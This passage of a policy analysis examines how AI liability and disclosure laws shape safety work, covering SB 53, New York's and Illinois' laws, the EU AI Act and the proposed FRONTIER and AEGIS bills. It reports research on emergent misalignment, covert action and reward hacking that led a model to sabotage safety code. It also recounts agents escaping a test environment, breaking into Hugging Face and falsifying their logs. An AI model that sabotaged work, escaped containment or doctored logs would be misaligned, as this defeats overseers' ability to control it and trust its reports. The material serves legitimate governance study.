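*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) found the same pattern in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Bad medical advice is a typical ordinary harm, so a developer that removes it from its training data to avoid lawsuits may also prevent much broader misalignment.

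Some evidence suggests that good behaviour spreads too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore models that had gone wrong in this way, even when the examples came from a different subject. But these models had behaved well until shortly before, and restoring good behaviour may be much easier than creating it.

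In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) taught two OpenAI models to consult written principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, before acting. They tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from the training. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Part of the improvement may be illusory, because the trained models more often recognised that they were being tested, which the researchers found made covert action less likely.

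An Anthropic experiment gives less reason to expect chatbot safety work to carry over. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model learnt to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

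The researchers then applied standard safety training based on ordinary chat conversations. The model behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations but remained misaligned when it acted as an agent. A developer worried about chatbot lawsuits might do this kind of training. The training could fix the conversations that lead to lawsuits but leave a more dangerous problem in place, while the good chat results made the model look safe.

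In the same experiment, the wider misbehaviour began with cheating on programming tests. Customers already dislike code that passes a test without doing its job, so preventing the cheating would address their complaint and remove the source of the wider misbehaviour. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also reduced the final misalignment by 75% to 90%, but the model went on cheating. Work that reduces the more dangerous misbehaviour therefore need not help customers.

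### What the chatbot suits changed

The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that families who sued chatbot companies over deaths and injuries alleged missing warnings and safeguards. Many of the changes that followed were warnings and safeguards of that kind.

The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued Character.AI in October 2024. The company announced a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line, a reminder after an hour of use, and changes to reduce minors' exposure to sensitive material. It later introduced a separate model for teenagers and activity reports for parents. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. That probably protected minors better than any of the earlier measures, but it did so by keeping them out of those conversations, and it had no obvious effect on how the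 models behaved with adults.

OpenAI changed both its model and the product around it. When Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In September it introduced parental controls, which let parents link accounts, set hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. It also began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering.

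In October 2025 OpenAI described a new version of its default model, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders rated 91% of the new model's answers acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model.

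The parental controls are narrow. The retraining could be more general, because safeguards that fade over a long conversation might also fade in an agent that works for days. But OpenAI measured the improvement in conversations about mental health, and Anthropic's experiment is a reason to doubt that it would spread to agents by itself. The new release tests may have the best chance of carrying over, if a company that learns to delay a model for one kind of failure becomes more willing to delay a model for another.

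It is also hard to tell how much of this the lawsuits caused. The Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California enacted a law on them the following month. Character.AI cited regulators' questions and news reports when it announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors. The lawsuits helped draw some of that attention, so their influence probably went beyond the threat of damages.

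Repairs made for consumer harms and meant to reduce catastrophic risk as well could also be counterproductive. For example, a developer that responded to a tragedy by making its chatbot gentler could make it less honest. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, including on medical advice, and the models agreed more readily with users' false beliefs.

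A badly designed liability rule might punish a company for adding a safeguard. Some versions of strict liability treat a product as having malfunctioned if it departs from what its maker intended. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, points out that a company that adds a safety measure usually intends the safe outcome itself. If its filter for harmful content misses one message, the product has departed from that intention, however well designed the filter is. Geistfeld calls this a perfection tax. This is a problem for Ramakrishnan's suggestion that courts might define a malfunction partly by the developer's specific intentions.

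Geistfeld would ask instead whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect perfection, so one failure would not automatically make the company liable. This test is sensible for people who use chatbots, but less helpful for the victims of a worm or a pathogen, who never saw a warning and had no expectations about the product.

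### Evidence from medical devices

Courts have influenced the direction of research in older industries, and the evidence is better than anything yet available for AI. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, start with a simple model in which a firm's effort to develop a new technology equals

*extra profit + (old injury risk − new injury risk) × liability cost per injury*.

The first term is the new technology's profit before liability, minus the old technology's. A higher liability cost therefore shifts effort from more dangerous designs to safer ones. For instance, if a safer design would earn $2 million less before liability but prevent five injuries, the firm will develop it only if each injury would cost the firm more than $400,000.

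Their study of American medical devices fits this account. Between 1985 and 2005, many states capped what patients could recover for pain, suffering and similar losses in malpractice cases. On average, a cap was associated with a 15% fall in medical device patents, and the fall was largest in specialties where patients sued most often. Apparently, doctors with less to fear from lawsuits wanted less equipment that helped them avoid mistakes, and inventors responded to that lower demand even though the lawsuits were against the doctors.

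The limits had no apparent effect on the most valuable patents. This is good news for medicine, since it suggests that patients lost few major inventions, but it is less promising for carry-over, since it may mean that liability mostly encourages modest improvements. The comparison with AI is loose, however, because a patent's value is not a reliable guide to whether the invention improves safety generally or only fixes a specific problem.

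More liability does not always produce more research. Galasso and Luo describe an older study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American manufacturers with higher expected liability costs spent relatively more on research, except where those costs were very high. A dispute over jaw implants shows how liability can discourage invention. Vitek, the leading maker, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had earned only a few thousand dollars from supplying material for the implants. DuPont won every case, but spent a decade and more than $40 million doing so.

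In response, other suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Over the next five years, patents on implants not involved in the litigation fell substantially relative to patents on other medical technology. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that take no part in designing or making the implants. A small company that sells testing tools to frontier developers could be sued as DuPont was, but without DuPont's money to defend itself. If it left the market, liability would have reduced the supply of general safety work.

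None of these studies measures catastrophic risk. Ordinary liability leads surgeons to buy a monitor that prevents a lawsuit next year, so its inventor can count on demand, but it creates no comparable demand for a safeguard against engineered pathogens.

### Wentworth's case for suing over everyday harms

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (2023) that ordinary lawsuits might teach companies to take test results seriously, even if the lawsuits funded no general research. He expects a developer whose model fails a safety test to hold some meetings, train the model until the warning disappears, and release it anyway under pressure from senior management. A company that had done this several times, and paid damages when the problem came back after release, would eventually build a process that can stop a launch.

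Wentworth would start an organisation to find people with claims against AI companies and supply them with lawyers. Its early cases might include a class action over hallucinations, a suit by a celebrity or politician over deepfakes, and suits by companies whose employees had used AI to fake reports. Wentworth thinks the last two would set more useful precedents because they involve someone misusing the model, and a developer that lost could no longer rely on blaming the user.

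The historical model is workers' compensation. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (Wentworth, 2023) recounts that factory workers once bore most of the cost of their own injuries. Workers' compensation made employers pay a fixed amount for almost any injury at work, whoever was at fault, and workers gave up the right to sue for more. Employers put guards on machines and made workers follow safety rules, and accidents became much less common. Financial responsibility changed how these companies operated, but the guards prevented the same injuries that employers were paying for. The history therefore does not show that employers also became better at avoiding disasters they did not have to pay for.

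Readers of the first post objected that companies might come to base safety decisions on avoiding lawsuits rather than on what is actually safe. Wentworth agreed that this was a reasonable worry but replied that it would be easier to redirect a company that already obeyed liability law than to make an indifferent one build a process that could block a release. An objector answered that companies would by then have learnt to lobby and would resist any extension of the law to catastrophic risks. Wentworth thought public fear of advanced AI might be strong enough to overcome that resistance.

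Doctors sometimes order unnecessary tests because the tests help to defend a malpractice suit, while hospitals neglect basic precautions such as hand-washing. Wentworth proposes stricter liability. If a hospital had to pay for harm whether or not it had ordered the tests, it would have no reason to order useless ones and would benefit from enforcing hand-washing. The same reasoning favours strict liability for AI developers, since under negligence they may accumulate paperwork that impresses a jury.

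Strict liability cannot remove the incentive to buy patches, though. A filter that actually prevents ordinary harm reduces the damages the developer owes, so in the table the developer buys it under a rule that makes it pay for all of that harm. Wentworth's mechanism has a similar gap. The company learns from another lawsuit when a superficial repair fails in everyday use, but if the repair fails only when a model could do enormous damage, the company learns nothing until the catastrophe.

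Wentworth also disagrees with Chen and Hua about damages above the actual harm. Wentworth opposes punitive damages because they can work like a ban. A company that pays only for the harm it does can keep selling a product whose benefits exceed that harm, but a large enough penalty forces it to stop. Wentworth allows a possible exception where harm is common but few victims sue. The argument against punitive damages is convincing if compensation covers all the harm a product is expected to do. When part of the expected harm is a catastrophe that no one could pay for, compensation alone leaves the product underpriced, and a moderate extra charge corrects this.

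The deepfake and fake-report cases raise a further difficulty because the user misuses the product deliberately. One reader compared them to suing Adobe over teenagers using Photoshop to forge driving licences. Wentworth replied that Adobe would add some protection, or pay the damages and raise its price slightly. Another reader pointed out that a designer can fix a confusing control once for every user, but a malicious user will look for a way around each new protection. A malicious user can also do almost unlimited damage, so a single case might bankrupt a company whose product does far more good than harm.

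Wentworth eventually proposed a compromise in which the manufacturer pays the victims and can recover the money from the person who caused the harm. The culprit would bear the cost of small harms, but the manufacturer would be left with whatever the culprit couldn't pay, so it would have a reason to find out who its customers were before selling them something dangerous. A frontier developer might then check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its models' most advanced hacking abilities, which would also help keep those abilities from someone planning a much larger attack.

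## Rules that make developers reveal risks

Fear of liability may discourage a developer from checking who its customers are or testing whether its model can hack, because doing so creates records that a victim's lawyer may later show to a jury. In a negligence case, an internal report of a danger helps prove that the developer could have foreseen the harm. It can also support punitive damages, because releasing a product despite a written warning may look reckless. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a boy burnt in a Ford Pinto, partly because Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was dangerous.

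### How the prospect of a lawsuit can discourage testing

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 20% chance of being able to attack computer networks without supervision, and that a $1 million test would show whether it can. If it can, releasing it will cause $200 million of expected damage. A $10 million safeguard would halve that damage, but the developer will pay for the safeguard only if the test reveals the danger. Victims have a 30% chance of winning in court if the developer never ran the test, and 90% if they can show the jury a report that warned of the danger.

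The developer runs the test if the report would stay secret, because testing lowers its expected costs from $12 million to $9 million. It skips the test if a jury would see the report, because testing would then raise those costs to $21 million. In both cases, the test would benefit society by cutting the combined cost of precautions and damage from $40 million to $23 million.

Courts can encourage testing by treating a failure to test as careless in itself. In this example, the developer would run the test if skipping it gave victims more than about a 53% chance of winning. But developers can't be sure that courts will treat skipping a test as careless, because courts have said so little about which tests a careful AI company runs.

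A legal duty to run the test and keep the results stops the developer from choosing not to know, provided that breaking the rule costs it more than the $9 million it saves by staying ignorant. But Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that if a law requires a company to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer or to do them badly.

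### From a safety framework to an emergency office

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American law of this kind. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A covered company that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

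The first requirement is to publish a safety framework explaining how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if so, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. The company must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. It chooses most of the content itself because, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. In the worm case, a developer that promised in its framework to run a hacking test before every release would have to do so, but a vaguer framework might not require the test.

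The next document is a report on each new model, due by the day of its release. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They can black out trade secrets and sensitive security details if they describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years.

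A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This comes close to the arrangement Arnold and Llerena warn about, because a company with no assessment has nothing to summarise. The framework limits the problem somewhat because it must describe how the company assesses the risks of internal use.

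When something goes wrong, the developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, without authorisation, if this causes death or injury
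- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The report can be very short. It must state the date of the incident, a plain description of it, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

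Employees may know about a danger that their company has left out of its reports. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with authority to address it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

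The whistleblower protection is strong but covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A network engineer who noticed AI agents moving through the company's servers might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of law and so helps less if the danger is serious but legal.

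Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports, must review them, and can forward them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The law does not expressly let the office forward developers' summaries about internal use, which may describe the most capable models, and it lets only staff who need to know see them. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, since federal agencies are better placed than a state emergency office to judge a threat to national security. SB 53 also gives the office no power to order a test or stop a release, and only the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

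### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and model reports as SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than SB 53's. A new office inside New York's financial regulator will oversee the Act and can write rules to implement it. The office could explain what counts as a model deceiving its developer without waiting for the legislature, but it could not change the statutory definition.

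Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. The law's disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, while large developers have until 2028 to adopt frameworks and hire independent auditors (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and a developer would find it awkward to follow their rules only in those states. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

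The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of these state laws because it directly requires testing. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including through simulated attacks. They must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it applies regardless of the provider's revenue. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

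A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and send a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. The public may see only summaries. The AI Office can demand further information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, have it restricted or withdrawn. Meta declined to sign when the Code appeared in July 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

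| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold (operations) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Annual revenue for the fullest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
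| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Financial regulator and attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

Computing power is a convenient threshold because a company knows how much it has used before it tests the model. But the figure is hard for outsiders to check, and a more efficient training method could produce an equally dangerous model below the threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

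### A $1 million fine and a $1 billion harm

California's maximum fine is $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion at which the three states' laws start to count damage as catastrophic. Every company that can owe that fine has revenue of more than $1 million a day.

Comparing these fines with the harm is a little unfair, because they punish secrecy and broken promises, and victims can still sue for the damage. A fine also only has to exceed what the developer gains by breaking the rule. In the testing example, the developer saved $9 million by not running the test. If its framework had promised that test, a $1 million fine would not have deterred it, even if the fine were certain, and neither would New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation. Under the EU rules, a company with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million, which is easily enough.

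SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its section on civil penalties mentions only large ones. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore hide an incident without owing that penalty. The gap matters because companies with fewer assets already have less to lose in a lawsuit.

Bad publicity may deter large developers more than the fines do. A public framework makes it easier for journalists and researchers to notice when a company breaks its commitments, and the first important dispute under SB 53 began this way.

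### What the first year of SB 53 revealed

In May 2026 OpenAI published its framework under SB 53, committing to assess each new model for cyber offence, biological, nuclear and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. By mid-September it had released several models, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any tiers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year.

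OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It had published evaluations of the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under that policy, it rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. This defence is reasonable for the risk categories that both the older policy and the newer framework cover, but much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy does not assess. If OpenAI never assessed that risk, it apparently broke its newer framework; if it did, SB 53 required a summary of the assessment in the model's report.

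The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI in February over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed that accusation too, saying the wording of its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous, according to Nolan (2026). Both disputes show that outsiders can check a company's promises against its publications without special access. They also show how a law that enforces only a company's own promises can discourage specific ones, because a developer that had never mentioned risk tiers would have been harder to accuse.

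The incident-reporting rules worked less well. SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. It is sensible to exclude some incidents, but it is hard to see why a state would want reports only after a frontier model had injured someone.

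Arnold and Llerena pointed out in July that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm of a kind the break-in did not cause, so only the deception category could apply. For that, OpenAI's models must have deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet because the actual damage fell far short of mass injury or destruction. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the gap will exist there too.

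It was also unclear at first whether the models had deceived anyone. In late August, outside investigators reported that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception considerably stronger. But this finding came more than two weeks after the state had announced its view, and only because OpenAI had given the investigators access. Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the law expects a company to establish such information before deciding whether to report an incident, when the report should be the means of obtaining it.

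The voluntary investigation had limits that a regulator might not have accepted. OpenAI restricted it to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company had responded properly. A report under SB 53 would hardly have helped, since it could be only a few sentences long. Arnold and Llerena would want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had received, how long detection took, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

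The EU's definition of a serious incident has a similar gap. It covers events that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. An agent that escaped and copied a stranger's data might cause none of these, and a near miss by definition would cause none. The Code of Practice narrows the gap by giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights. However, the Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, so it might not have covered the unreleased prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack.

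California's main enforcement step so far came from Hugging Face and OpenAI's voluntary disclosure of the attack rather than from an incident report. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack in September and, at the end of the month, subpoenaed OpenAI about this and other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information. The Federal Trade Commission is examining the whole industry, and attorneys general from 15 states have separately asked OpenAI for information, as Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. A subpoena can obtain far more information than the short statement SB 53 requires, but officials first need to know that there is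 something to investigate.

Little else from the confidential filings has become public. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

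A broader definition now has fairly wide support. OpenAI itself asked for stronger safeguards in SB 53 in August (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to include loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and the resulting proposals, published on 18 November, would expand incident reporting (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The legislature would still have to act on them.

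Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or exposes a security failure, whether or not anyone was hurt. To keep the burden reasonable, they would ask for little detail about most events and let companies report the less urgent ones periodically. Officials would then learn of near misses even when no victim wanted to sue. This seems clearly better than the present rule, though an agency that received hundreds of reports would need enough experts to identify the important ones.

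### Can disclosure work without required precautions?

Critics of SB 53 doubt that publishing plans makes anyone safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks. A company can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the change and a reason, and some may well do so. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has warned that many frontier companies are quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

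Defenders of disclosure rules answer that legislators do not yet know which precautions to require. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues (2026) say that early rules may lock in bad policies, while late ones may leave people unprotected. They argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They accept that it is only a first step and that the state needs fuller reports of serious incidents and better ways to check what companies say.

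This defence is convincing if someone uses the evidence. In the earlier illustration of two firms, one of which could cause a $1 trillion accident, giving each firm its own safety standard instead of a shared one saved society a further $91 million. If the regulator needs disclosure to tell the firms apart, disclosure is worth up to $91 million, but only if the regulator has the power to set standards. Disclosure alone leaves the total cost about as high as under liability alone, unless publicity or pressure from employees leads the more dangerous firm to spend more on care.

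## Rules that require precautions or stop a release

A regulator that knows which developer is dangerous still needs the power to act. Legislators could require developers to meet a standard of precaution, send in outside reviewers, or let an official halt a model. Congress has done none of this for frontier AI, but two proposals show in some detail how it could. One is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. The other is the AEGIS Act, a draft that Anthropic has shared with a few congressional offices.

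### What a damages award cannot do

Damages cannot make a developer pay for a precaution that does not save it money. The targeted programme in the earlier table cost $50 million and would have cut expected catastrophic harm by $1.6 billion, but the developer had no reason to fund it under any multiple of ordinary damages. A regulator can require such a programme if someone can say what it should contain.

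A damages award also binds only the company that loses the case. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers are each deciding whether to spend six weeks strengthening the containment around a new model. The work costs $100 million and would save the developer $200 million in expected damages, so each would gain $100 million if both did it. If only one does it, $400 million in profit moves to the rival that releases first. Each developer is therefore $300 million better off skipping the work, whatever its rival does, and neither does it. A rule that binds both solves the problem, as long as breaking it costs more than $300 million.

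The developers could instead agree to do the work together, but competitors that agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a slower pace of AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

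The subscribers will probably need better evidence than matching public statements, since companies may express the same opinion without a deal. But even a weak suit can make lawyers nervous about safety talks between rivals. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. A statute avoids most of this difficulty because companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with each other, so a developer that wants to slow down has a selfish reason to prefer a public rule.

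Finally, courts award damages after harm has occurred, though they can issue an injunction to prevent it. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an injunction that would stop the company from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. But a plaintiff first has to find out about the danger, and the judge then has to decide what "adequate" means without guidance from a legislature.

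### A standard for how much risk to remove

The FRONTIER Act would give an under secretary of commerce for AI security 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The under secretary would have to publish a draft and consider public comments before finalizing the requirements, and would then review them every year. They could cover how a developer sets risk thresholds, tests its models, protects their weights and decides whether to release them. Because developers would have to follow their frameworks as well as publish them, these requirements are the bill's most direct way to make precautions compulsory.

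These duties apply only to a "large" developer, meaning one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A research company that spends billions but sells nothing would be exempt however dangerous its models are, which is strange because a company with no customers can still lose control of a model.

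A developer that breaks its framework could owe $1 million per violation for each day it continues. In the example of the two rivals, the fines would take 300 days to cancel the gain from skipping the containment work. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which would matter more than the fine to a company in a hurry.

Under the bill, a developer has done enough if it has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets this test if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The test can therefore pass a model that lacks a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and expected catastrophic harm of $4 billion, and a $50 million safeguard would halve that harm. The safeguard is clearly worth having, but the model passes without it because its expected benefits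 already exceed its expected harm. A negligence court would consider the missing safeguard itself. The under secretary could fix this by writing stricter requirements for frameworks, or Congress could require every precaution whose benefit to society exceeds its cost.

The quality of the rules would also depend on the office that writes them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill neglects that office, and the bill's text supports the criticism. The bill provides for the under secretary in a definition, sets aside no money for staff, and authorises fees only to pay for a register of developers.

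AEGIS would give officials much less discretion than FRONTIER. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who describes AEGIS's rulemaking powers as almost nonexistent and FRONTIER's as very strong. AEGIS would require developers to test for serious risks and publish safety plans, but Congress would probably have to pass another law to require any new precaution.

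### Reviewers with a licence to lose

A statute can have independent organisations judge models instead of officials. FRONTIER would require "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, including models used only inside the company. It would judge whether the precautions were good enough, whereas the annual audit that the bill would require of all large developers checks only whether a company followed its own framework.

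The verifier would report at least every six months. Suppose it reports on 1 March that a model can write a dangerous worm and recommends a better filter. The developer must tell the verifier by 15 March what it will do, and the verifier has until 22 March to judge whether that is enough. The developer must then send that judgement and a summary of the main findings to the under secretary by 31 March. If something changes between reports, the verifier has seven days to say that its earlier conclusion no longer holds. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check another verifier's findings.

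The bill has no obvious remedy if the developer declines to install the filter. It lists fines for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or submit the required reports, but none for failing to make a recommended repair. The under secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which might provide a remedy, although the bill places that instruction among the rules for verifiers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants Congress to give the government more tools to make companies fix such problems early.

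The first reviews would also be slow to arrive. If the bill became law in December 2026, the licensing rules would be due in June 2027. Developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so even without delays a company could wait until mid-2028 to do so.

Developers may also hire whichever verifier is easiest to please. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and the under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved prove inadequately protected, unless the verifier had recommended adequate repairs that the developer did not make. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but a weak one if officials wait for disasters to find out who was lenient. If five models each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, a catastrophe would become more likely than not only after about 14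 years. Checking one verifier's work against another's would reveal leniency much sooner.

Evaluators under AEGIS would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock thinks licensing is the bare minimum, because evaluators will otherwise compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He prefers AEGIS in other respects, because its evaluators would work with a developer continuously and its provisions on their access to information are better.

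Continuous access may be hard to achieve even when a company is willing. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators access like an employee's, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. A statute could specify what evaluators are entitled to see. Companies will resist, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to the auditing rules in an earlier draft of FRONTIER.

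### Who could halt a model

FRONTIER would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its thresholds for a catastrophe are much the same as those in the state laws. A verifier that finds such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

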